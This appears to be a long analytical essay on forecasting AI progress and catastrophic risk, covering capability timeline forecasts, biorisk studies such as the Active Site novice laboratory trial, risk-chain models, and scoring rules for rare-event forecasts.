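The AI Futures Project now prefers to extend the speed-up itself. Let *U* be how many times faster programmers at an AI company work with AI than without it. The group assumes that the excess over 1 grows exponentially:

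$$U=1+(U_0-1)\,2^{m/d}$$

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, starts from a speed-up of 2, assumes that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and assumes that AI could replace a company's programmers at a speed-up of 20. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026. If today's speed-up were only 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible value, reaching 20 would take 44 months. The doubling time is just as uncertain, since it is based partly on surveys in which Anthropic's employees guessed how much AI was helping them.

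Sarma and colleagues recommend preparing for the situations such forecasts describe, as defence planners do with contingencies, without relying on the dates. They suggest deciding in advance what would trigger a change of plan, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks. This advice is sensible for a scenario with a good record on the direction of progress but a less certain one on its speed.

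### The record in 2025 and 2026

These are some of the forecasts that events have already tested. The first five come from a survey of 421 volunteers taken around the start of 2025, and the others from LEAP:

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software), end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
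| OSWorld (using a computer), end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
| Yearly revenue rate of three AI companies, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| FrontierMath, 2030 (experts) | 75% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro Hard (programming), 2026 (experts) | 14% | At least 33% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

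The volunteers did best on FrontierMath, but only because many of them answered late. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that o3's score, announced a year before the deadline, had already beaten the median forecast made before the announcement. Epoch AI describes the volunteers as mostly junior people in AI, half of whom expected machines to do every job better than humans by 2030. Even they underestimated hacking ability and revenue. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risk to "high" during 2025, which it did.

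The programming result is less striking than it looks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025, a level the median expert had not expected until the end of 2030. But a reader pointed out that this meant solving 5 of 15 problems. With so few problems, the 95% range for the model's true success rate runs from about 12% to 62%.

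Benjamin Todd, who founded the advice organisation 80,000 Hours, scored a wider set of forecasts in October 2026. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most, that AI experts had underestimated it less, and that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had also expected too little progress on AI tests.

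Todd has a stake in this verdict. In March 2025 he argued that AGI had a significant chance of arriving by 2030, and critics accused him of believing company hype. He is also a member of LEAP and was grading himself alongside his rivals. He reports his own misses, including forecasts of 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026 and 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro. He gives the actual LiveCodeBench Pro score by the end of 2025 as 53%, well above the institute's 33%. Three of his formal forecasts fell within his stated range, and the other two predicted much slower progress than occurred.

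Scoring forecasts before their deadlines also tends to reveal the ones that were too low. If AI passes a 2030 forecast in 2026, the forecast was clearly too low, but nobody can show that a 2030 forecast was too high until 2030. Scores on different AI tests tend to rise together, so a dozen misses in the same direction may all come from one mistake about the general pace of progress. For both reasons, the underestimates are real but are weaker evidence of a permanent bias than they would be if they were independent and all the deadlines had passed.

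### The mathematics problem

The largest miss was in mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median forecast was that AI would solve an unsolved problem like the Millennium Prize Problems in about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these seven problems in 2000. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow.

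Other forecasters were closer, but still late. About a year before the event, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts, whose median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. A quarter said at least 81%, and another quarter said 30% or less. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median answer to *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) was December 2035, but only 17 people had answered, and the question also requires publication in a journal. Todd had given a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had expected a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few to predict the breakthrough, and Marcus had called his forecast "pure fantasy".

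In August 2026 OpenAI announced that its Astra model had solved ten major open mathematics problems. There had been little warning, even in the weeks just before. The list in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* includes no Millennium problem, and an OpenAI researcher said the company had tried other major problems without success.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI researchers' median date for machines outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 in a 2022 survey to 2047 in a 2023 survey. But the researchers surveyed in 2023 didn't expect all occupations to be fully automatable until 2116. The two milestones are very similar, so the 69-year gap between them is a reason not to take any single date from these surveys literally.

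### Why most forecasts were too low

Many forecasters expected AI to return to an older, slower trend. Todd says that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the two trends, which was a reasonable hedge. There was also a specific argument for a slowdown. AI companies had been rapidly increasing the computing power they used for reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, and *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of total computing power.

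The panel's later forecasts implied growth well below the old trend. In spring 2026 the median expert expected an 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours by December, but gave only an even chance of reaching eight hours by 2030. Going from 3.4 to eight hours takes 1.2 doublings, which over at least three years means one doubling every two and a half years or longer, compared with every seven months on the old trend. Superforecasters expected eight hours by 2028 and the public by 2037. Superforecasters expected faster growth than the experts on this question, so their low forecasts in 2025 may not show a fixed habit of forecasting slow growth.

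Todd also admits that he read scores on a linear scale, and says his forecasts improved once he stopped. Outdated starting figures caused further errors. The volunteers who forecast AI revenue saw a figure of $4.7 billion, based partly on four-month-old data, when the true figure was $6.4 billion. But even if they had tripled the correct figure, which was the top of the range of growth rates many of them used, they would have forecast $19.2 billion, far below the actual $30.4 billion.

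Caution probably contributed too. Some volunteers predicted low hacking scores because they thought companies would avoid publishing results that made their models look dangerous. People who have done well in geopolitical tournaments have also learned that dramatic change usually comes more slowly than the news suggests. This is a good rule, but it fails when a technology speeds up.

### Where forecasters expected too much

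Company leaders made the boldest forecasts. In December 2024 Elon Musk thought it increasingly likely that AI would surpass any single human by the end of 2025. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* gives the end of 2026 as his later date for AGI. In January 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, and Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AGI during President Trump's second term. Amodei's and Altman's forecasts could still come true.

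Todd suggests that what the leaders promised within six months usually took six to 18 months. This rough correction has worked well, at least for test results. It's harder to apply to AGI, because the leaders can also decide what counts as AGI. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might one day date AGI to about that time. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the model scored 99.9% on a test of learning new puzzles with OpenAI's own supporting software, but 62.7% with the standard version. It also reports that the test's organisers don't regard even a perfect score as proof of AGI.

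Forecasters also overestimated some narrower measures. AI 2027 predicted a top score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. The survey volunteers expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but about 0.6% did.

Todd and most other forecasters expected AI to have no large effects on jobs or economic growth by late 2026, and so far they have been right. LEAP's median expert expected white-collar employment in the United States to grow by 2% by 2030, well below the 6.8% implied by past trends but far from the collapse that Musk has suggested. In May 2025, Amodei warned of 10–20% unemployment within one to five years, so it is too early to judge his warning. The evidence so far suggests that forecasters can underestimate AI's capabilities and still be right about its economic effects. Karger, Kuusela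 and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found a similar split among economic forecasts, with experts disagreeing mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy and less about how soon it would arrive.

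## Getting from capability to harm

Forecasters could predict exactly when AI will match expert virologists and still not know how likely an epidemic is. Someone would have to try to cause one using AI, overcome obstacles that AI doesn't remove, such as a lack of practical skill, and get past defences such as policing and vaccines. Jackson and colleagues therefore call capabilities sources of risk. How much harm follows depends on who uses them and how well the targets can defend themselves.

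### Multiplying along the chain

Let *T* be an attempted attack in a given year, *S* the attacker's success in making a working weapon, and *F* the failure of the defences that could still prevent a catastrophe. Then

$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = P(T)\,P(S \mid T)\,P(F \mid T, S)$$

Suppose the three probabilities are 10%, 20% and 10%. Their product, the yearly risk, is 0.2%, and AI that doubles the attacker's chance of success raises it to 0.4%. But if the forecaster has overestimated the chance of an attempt tenfold, the true figures are 0.02% and 0.04%. An error in one estimate changes the result by the same factor, however good the other estimates are. The forecaster would still be right that the AI doubles the risk, so a claim about relative risk can be correct even when the estimate of absolute risk is badly wrong.

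Errors in the estimates for several links multiply. If all three estimates are three times too high, the result is 27 times too high. Independent errors partly cancel, but if each estimate is typically off by a factor of three, the result is still typically off by a factor of about seven.

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) models a longer chain of steps for one narrow case, in which a lone attacker or very small group starts an epidemic with an engineered virus. The model has six inputs: the number of people with a given level of training, the share of them with the necessary skill, the share security measures would stop, the share who would try, the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic, and the number of deaths. Righetti estimated these from past cases, comparisons with other fields, a forecasting survey and interviews.

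Righetti then models an AI that enables a further 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helps with planning. The number of people able to carry out an attack rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, from 0.15% to about 1%, because Righetti assumes that the newly able people are less likely to try than the specialists who could already do it. Expected deaths rise from about 2,000 to 14,000 a year. These are averages over many years with no epidemic and a rare year with perhaps millions of deaths.

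Righetti's 90% ranges are very wide: 0.02–1.4% without the new AI and 0.15–13% with it. Six specialists and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave similar medians, 0.1% and 0.6%. They were responding to Righetti's report, though, so their agreement is weaker evidence than separate estimates would have been.

### The 2025 epidemic study

A forecaster can judge the whole chain at once, instead of estimating each link, by giving a conditional forecast. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) collected such forecasts in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the full version of the Forecasting Research Institute's epidemic study. The 46 experts and 22 generalists first forecast the risk of an epidemic in 2028, then forecast it again under 13 assumptions about the results of AI tests in early 2026.

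The median expert's forecast rose from 0.3% to 1.5% on the assumption that AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the troubleshooting test. Some other assumptions raised it about as much, and the generalists gave similar answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 78% of the experts had a doctorate, and 59% knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

Anyone who gave both figures must have thought AI had at most a 20% chance of matching the virologists by early 2026, since a 20% chance of a 1.5% risk would account for the whole 0.3%. Most experts expected the capabilities in the study to arrive between 2030 and 2040. But OpenAI's o3 model had matched the virologists by April 2025, and AI had probably met another of the conditions too, on long written questions about biological threats.

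The risk did not necessarily become 1.5%. When AI passes a test five years early, it may be because AI is more advanced than the experts thought, or because the test covers less of what an attacker needs than they thought. In the second case, 1.5% was too high. The experts gave their figure before they could know which explanation applied.

A later survey suggests that forecasters did not switch to the higher number. After the o3 result was public, the institute asked 77 people about a similar event in 2028, and their median forecast was again 0.3%. These were different people, some of whom may not have heard about o3, and the definition was slightly broader because it also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Even so, the first panel's conditional forecast was a poor guide to the second panel's forecast after the condition was met.

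The study also asked experts how safeguards would change the risk. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, the median expert put the risk at 1.25%. That estimate fell to 0.4% if the models were protected against misuse and orders for genetic material were screened, so the two safeguards together would remove about nine-tenths of the increase.

### A trial with 153 beginners

In the summer of 2025 Active Site, a research non-profit, directly tested one step between capability and harm. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report recruiting 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, without the models' usual biological safeguards, and 76 to use only the internet. Both groups spent eight weeks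 on tasks that stood in for parts of making a virus. Assessors judged the results without knowing which group each participant was in.

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The 95% range for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have done anything from cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to more than doubling it. If one more person had succeeded with AI and one fewer without it, the AI group would have had the higher success rate.

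Results on the individual tasks were slightly more favourable to AI. The group with AI succeeded more often on four of the five tasks, with the widest gap in growing human cells (69% against 55%). Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

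Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* found that 5.2% of participants with AI and 6.6% without it completed all three tasks. The paper attributes these low rates to multiplying three separate chances, but multiplying the average success rates gives only 2.0% and 1.2%. People who are good at one task are probably good at the others, and participants had to pass one of the three before starting another. Treating the steps of an attack as independent in a risk model would make the attack look several times less likely than it is.

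### What the forecasters expected

Before they saw any results, the 77 forecasters in the later survey had predicted how many participants would complete all three tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute reported these medians:

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

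The remaining 30 were biosecurity experts, and their medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. Active Site's own planning figures had been even more optimistic than the panel's, at 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it.

Despite its small sample, the trial shows clearly that the panel overestimated how many beginners with AI would succeed. If the true success rate had been the 27% the panel forecast, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million. The trial is weaker evidence that the panel overestimated how much difference AI would make, because the panel's medians imply that AI would multiply the success rate by about 2.25, which is still inside the trial's range.

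The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the actual success rates, but their medians imply a ratio of 1.3, the closest of any group to the trial's combined estimate of 1.4. The superforecasters' medians imply a ratio of 2. The virologists may have forgotten how hard laboratory work is for a beginner while judging AI's help fairly well. This explanation is tentative, because there were only 17 virologists and the differences between the groups' forecasts were not statistically significant.

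Three months later the institute surveyed 65 of the forecasters again, after showing them the results. Their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Only 26 people lowered their estimates, while 30 kept them and nine raised them. A small change makes sense because the survey counted accidental laboratory leaks as human-caused outbreaks, and those have little to do with whether AI can teach beginners.

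The forecasters also estimated the risk under two possible results of a 2026 repeat of the trial. If 25% of participants succeeded with AI and 5% without, their median estimate would be 0.7%. If half succeeded with AI, it would be 1.3%. They thought neither result was likely, and expected 7% of the AI group to succeed in 2026 and 11% in a 2030 repeat.

### How long the result will last

The trial tested models from mid-2025, and companies launched four new leading models while it was running, according to a METR (2026) post by one of the trial's researchers. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst case. A real attacker might have more experience, more time or better software than the participants, but would also have to obtain the materials and working laboratory that the trial provided. The trial was also too small to detect a moderate effect reliably. If AI had doubled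 the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of showing a statistically significant difference.

Participants also had to learn how to use the AI. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image, even though a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a failed experiment. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group became somewhat less confident that AI was helping them, while the group without it became more confident that it would have helped.

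*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) suggests that bad advice was part of the problem. It uses participants' conversations and notebooks to re-examine the task on which the AI group had done slightly worse. Before the hands-on work, participants had to make some choices that needed only a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, of whom 12 (21%) finished the task. The reanalysis found that only 29 had used a combination that could have worked, so the success rate at the hands-on stage could be as high as 41%. The people who chose correctly may have been more skilful, so 41% is probably too high for the whole group.

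The 2025 models made several important mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, and they handled badly written questions much worse. If wrong advice held beginners back as much as a lack of manual skill did, better models could help them more even if people learned laboratory work the same way. The forecasters' 7% for a 2026 repeat allows for very little improvement.

Medical trials are also hard to keep up to date. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) reports that the median randomised trial was published 21 months after the release of the AI model it tested. Active Site was quick by this standard, publishing six months after its trial ended, but setting up and running the trial had taken four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million. METR's post proposes running similar trials about every six months, with quicker tests in between. The large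 AI companies could afford this, and it would show whether a rising test score still means what it meant in the last trial.

### Too little on tests, too much in practice

In the two studies, forecasters made errors in opposite directions. They expected AI to take at least five more years to match the virologists on a written test, but it did so within months. They then expected AI to help beginners in a laboratory much more than it did. The first error fits the wider record of AI beating forecasts on tests, while the evidence for the second comes from a single trial.

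*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes an experiment in which 57 beginners worked on demanding biology problems, with or without AI, but did no laboratory work. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and on some tests they beat experts. However, they did worse than the AI models did alone, which suggests that some capability is lost before laboratory work begins. Hong and colleagues propose that beginners may not know what to ask or may fail to notice a wrong answer, whereas the models working alone were given questions that experts had written in precise technical language.

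Professional scientists seem to have a similar experience. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 study by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory.

Opposite errors can also cancel out. Suppose a forecaster underestimates the chance of a capability by a factor of five and overestimates how much it would help an attacker by the same factor. The estimate of the overall risk will be right. But if a test then shows that a new model has the capability, the estimate will rise to five times what it should be.

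### Two ways to model the chain

A conditional forecast doesn't show which link between capability and harm the forecaster had in mind, so researchers have begun to build models that estimate each link separately. Jackson and colleagues compare two approaches, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts. Developers of both approaches helped write the comparison.

Scenario-based estimation, which Malcolm Murray and others set out in 2025, is one way to get from an AI's capabilities to the harm they could cause. Analysts choose a representative attack and divide it into steps. They estimate how often attackers try it, how likely they are to complete each step, and how much damage a successful attack does. Past incidents provide a baseline for attacks without AI. Experts then judge how much each number would change if an AI reached a given score on a test. The analysts turn these judgments into probability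 distributions, then repeatedly draw a value from each one and calculate the damage, which gives a range instead of a single figure.

When the researchers applied their method to cyberattacks, they used scores from two hacking tests and allowed AI to affect the number of attackers, the number of attacks each one makes, the chance of success at each step and the damage. AI raised the risk across the different types of attack, in some by making new attacks possible and in others by letting attackers work faster or with less skill.

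The second approach uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect causes to effects. Each factor has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its direct causes. For example, the table for a defence might give one probability of failure if the attacker has a certain skill and another if the attacker lacks it. New evidence about one factor updates the probabilities of the others.

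| | Scenario-based estimation | Bayesian network |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | One specific attack, step by step | The factors that together make a threat serious, including defences |
| Main inputs | Past incidents, AI test scores and expert judgments about each step | Expert judgments about how each factor depends on its causes, updated with evidence |
| Main output | A range for yearly damage, and the steps that hold attackers back most | The chance that the risk exceeds a limit set in advance |
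| Main weakness | Leaves out attacks that nobody modelled | Needs many probabilities, and a standard version can't represent feedback |

Each yes-or-no cause added to a factor in a network doubles the number of probabilities needed, so a factor with five causes needs 32 and one with ten needs 1,024. Few experts could give 1,024 considered answers about something that has never happened. Scenario models need fewer inputs but usually treat them as independent, which would have badly understated success in the Active Site trial. That assumption is also doubtful for AI itself, because a model that is good at one step of an attack is likely to be good at others. Allowing for such links is hard because ten inputs form 45 pairs, any of which could be related.

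Scenario models seem more useful to an official choosing between safeguards, because they show which step is holding attackers back. A network is better for deciding whether a risk has crossed a legal limit. Jackson and colleagues recommend using several models and comparing them. Two models may give different estimates of the yearly damage but rank the same safeguard first, and that ranking may be enough for the official to choose.

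Most models of both kinds describe a single moment, although attackers, defenders and AI all keep changing. One response is to automate the forecasts. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a dashboard on which several AI models estimate catastrophic risks every week. According to its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), the models also give conditional forecasts for faster or slower AI progress. This is much quicker than assembling a panel, but it relies on AI systems to assess the risks they might pose. Jackson and colleagues worry that such estimates could become biased in ways that are hard to detect, especially when there are few real events to check them against.

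Neither approach has been tested against real catastrophes, because the ones they describe have not happened and records of near misses are poor. Researchers can still check some steps separately. Righetti's scenario, for example, requires a trial in which AI enables a further 10% of science graduates to make influenza. In the Active Site trial, which used easier tasks, the success rate was 1.4 percentage points lower with AI, with a rough 95% range from 9 points lower to 6 points higher. That is good evidence that AI had not reached Righetti's threshold for beginners in mid-2025. No trial can measure how many people would attempt an attack or how often an attack would become an epidemic, and an error in either estimate changes the final risk just as much.

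## Testing a forecast of something that has not happened

If one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance this year and another gives it 1%, both expect nothing to happen, and both look right if nothing does. To tell which forecaster is better, researchers need a rule for grading probabilities and enough outcomes for the grades to differ.

### Two ways to grade a probability

The Brier score is the squared distance between the forecast *f* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

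$$(f-o)^2$$

The logarithmic score looks only at the probability *q* that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. Written as a penalty, it is

$$-\ln q$$

Lower is better on both. Suppose the true chance is 0.1%:

| | Forecast of 0.1% | Forecast of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score if nothing happens | 0.000001 | 0.0001 |
| Brier score if the event happens | 0.998 | 0.980 |
| Average Brier score | 0.000999 | 0.001080 |
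| Logarithmic penalty if nothing happens | 0.0010 | 0.0101 |
| Logarithmic penalty if the event happens | 6.91 | 4.61 |
| Average logarithmic penalty | 0.0079 | 0.0146 |

Forecasting a 0.1% risk as 1%, ten times too high, worsens a forecaster's Brier score by 0.000081 on average. Saying 60% for a fair coin toss worsens it by 0.01 on average, more than a hundred times as much. The logarithmic score penalizes the tenfold error more heavily, by an average of 0.0067, which is about a third of its penalty for the coin forecast.

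The Brier and logarithmic scores are both proper, so forecasters do best on average by giving the true probability. But the two scores can rank wrong forecasts differently. In *The problem with the Brier score*, Jewson (2018) compares two forecasts of an event with a true chance of 1 in 1,000, one of zero and one of 1 in 400. The forecast of zero gets the better average Brier score because it is closer to the true chance in absolute terms. Jewson regards zero as a failure and 1 in 400 as a reasonable attempt, and wants meteorologists to stop using the Brier score. In *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) think the choice depends on the use, and that the logarithmic score may suit alarm systems, where overconfidence can lead to deaths. The same argument applies to forecasts of catastrophes, where overconfidence carries the same risk.

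### Waiting 331 years

Each year without the event is slightly more likely if the true chance is 0.1% than if it is 1%. After *n* such years, the record favours 0.1% by a ratio of

$$\left(\frac{0.999}{0.99}\right)^n$$

The ratio reaches 20 to 1 after about 331 years without the event. If the event happened once, the ratio would fall tenfold and would need about 254 more years without the event to return to its earlier level.

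The calculation also requires a constant hazard rate. A 331-year record ending today would have begun in about 1695, and would provide very little evidence about a technology invented in the last decade. If the hazard changes every year, even a perfect record only shows which forecasters were right about past years.

Earthquake forecasters can divide a country into thousands of squares and forecast each one, while forecasters of global catastrophes have only one planet to observe. Serafini and colleagues found that even 10,000 trials often fail to show which of two forecasts, 0.1% or 0.033%, is correct. A chance of 0.1% is comparable to the estimate for a strong earthquake near L'Aquila, Italy, in the days before one struck. When the true probability was 0.1%, the Brier score was inconclusive 79% of the time and the logarithmic score 70%. When it was 0.033%, both scores were inconclusive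 about 85% of the time.

A poorly chosen scoring rule can favor a wrong forecast over the correct one. Earthquake researchers have also used a betting score, which rewards forecasters according to how their probabilities compare with other people's. Serafini and colleagues examined a case in which such a score compares each forecast with a reference forecast that is five times too high. Across 10,000 trials, a forecast three times too low scored best a third of the time, and the correct forecast almost never did.

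Probabilities of a few percent are easier to test. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman, quoted in an article from the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, found that forecasters gained most from precision when describing very small probabilities. He gives the difference between 5% and 2% as an example that matters for policy. If the true chance is 2%, about 250 independent questions would on average favour 2% over 5% by 20 to 1. Separating 0.1% from 0.25%, the same ratio, would take about 5,100 questions. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) quotes a 2013 remark by Nassim Taleb and Philip Tetlock that nobody had worked out how to run a tournament for probabilities below 1%, and that nobody would live long enough to finish one.

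### Scoring the size of a disaster

A yes-or-no question also ignores severity. An epidemic that kills 100,001 people and one that kills 100 million both count as a "yes" in the epidemic study. Forecasters could instead give a probability for every possible death toll, but scoring the whole range doesn't solve the problem. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove that average scores can't distinguish features of the extreme end of a distribution, such as how quickly the probability falls as the damage grows. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) shows that, for a given proper score, a forecast can treat extremes wrongly and still score almost as well as the true distribution.

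A fair test of a forecaster has to include the years when they gave a warning and nothing happened. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) shows that judging forecasts only by the disasters that did happen rewards people for exaggerating. In the example above, the forecaster who said 1% gets the better score whenever the event happens, even though 0.1% was correct, and someone who had said 50% would score better still.

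### What the 2022 tournament has shown so far

Since the catastrophe itself can't provide a score, researchers look for something related that can. The most direct substitute is a set of short-term questions on the same subject. The 2022 tournament on threats to humanity included many of these, and 38 had answers by mid-2025. (The Forecasting Research Institute counts 172 questions in all, probably because it treats different parts or dates of a question separately.)

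Superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts did much better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

The two groups differed more on AI. These are the probabilities they gave to results that AI went on to achieve:

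| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI test scores, but the experts gave the actual results two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But scores on AI tests tend to rise together, and if the four results count as only one piece of evidence, the ratio is closer to 3 to 1.

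Both groups expected more progress in climate technology than there was. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 320,000 from the superforecasters and 600,000 from the experts. The experts had expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. This may partly explain why the two groups' overall scores were so close.

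Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple methods, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median forecast did slightly better than assuming no change, but no better than extending the trend. The institute points out that many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Assuming no change scores very well on such questions, and would continue to do so until a catastrophe happened.

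### Do the more accurate forecasters see more risk?

The institute found that the correlations between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their various estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. If the most accurate people had also given higher estimates of long-term risk, that would have been some reason to worry more.

This is weak evidence that no relationship exists, because 38 questions are too few to measure individual skill well. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) uses simulated contests to show that even 100 questions may not reveal who is more accurate in the long run. If every question is a toss-up, and one forecaster always says 50% while another is always ten percentage points off, the worse forecaster still gets the better Brier score about 14% of the time over 100 questions and 31% of the time over 38. With this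 much luck in the scores, only a strong correlation would be detectable.

The questions were also poorly suited to separating people who worry about AI from people who don't. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, participants agreed much more about what AI would do in the near term than about its risks. Two people who make the same forecast for a mathematics test will get the same score, even if they disagree about the risk of extinction.

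More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, but some answers will give researchers very little evidence about which group forecasts better. Hadshar gives the median chance of a catastrophe caused by AI by that year as 0.35% among AI experts and 0.01% among superforecasters. If none happens, the result will favour the superforecasters by only 1.003 to 1. Researchers should learn more from the question of whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%, so a "yes" would favour the experts by 9 to 1, and a "no" would favour the superforecasters by about 1.1 to 1.

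### From slow questions to fast ones

The best evidence that anyone can forecast world politics over decades comes from questions that researchers chose because the answers change slowly. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) examined forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about which countries would declare that they had nuclear weapons, and which countries' borders would change, over the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy fell over longer periods, and it fell faster on the subjects where specialists had no advantage.

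Tetlock and colleagues wanted to give the forecasters "a sporting chance", so they used only quantities with a rate of change between 5% and 25% over 25 years. That leaves out both very rare events and fast-moving technologies. They also acknowledge other weaknesses in the study, including small samples, a crude measure of expertise and a rushed schedule. The specialists' advantage depended partly on what happened during the forecast period. It would have been larger if Iran had built a nuclear bomb before 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war.

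Skill on slow questions could even be misleading about fast ones, because the habit that works on one kind of question fails on the other. Suppose two forecasters answer 38 questions, of which 34 are about things that stay the same and four are about things that change. One always gives a 95% chance of no change, and the other always gives 80%:

| Chance given to "no change" | Penalty on 34 slow questions | Penalty on 4 fast questions | Total |
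|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.7 | 12.0 | 13.7 |
| 80% | 7.6 | 6.4 | 14.0 |

Their total logarithmic penalties are almost the same, but the forecaster who said 80% did much better on the questions about change. These numbers are invented, but the tournament's results were similar, with scores about equal overall and a clear gap on AI. A single accuracy score is therefore a poor guide to whom to believe about a fast-moving technology. Organisers should publish separate scores for fast-moving and slow-moving subjects.

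Some of the skill probably carries over. Superforecasters are practised at reading a question closely and avoiding overconfidence, which helps on any subject. Forecasters can also adjust to a faster pace. When Epoch AI checked forecasts for the end of 2025, most of the median forecasts for AI tests were close to the results. But those forecasts covered only a year, and LEAP's panel still forecast too low on several longer-range questions.

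### Predicting other people's answers

For its questions about 2100, the tournament used reciprocal scoring, which pays forecasters for predicting what another group will say. In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues asked 1,284 members of the public ten questions about the end of the month, on subjects such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. In that experiment, reciprocal scoring worked about as well as paying for accuracy.

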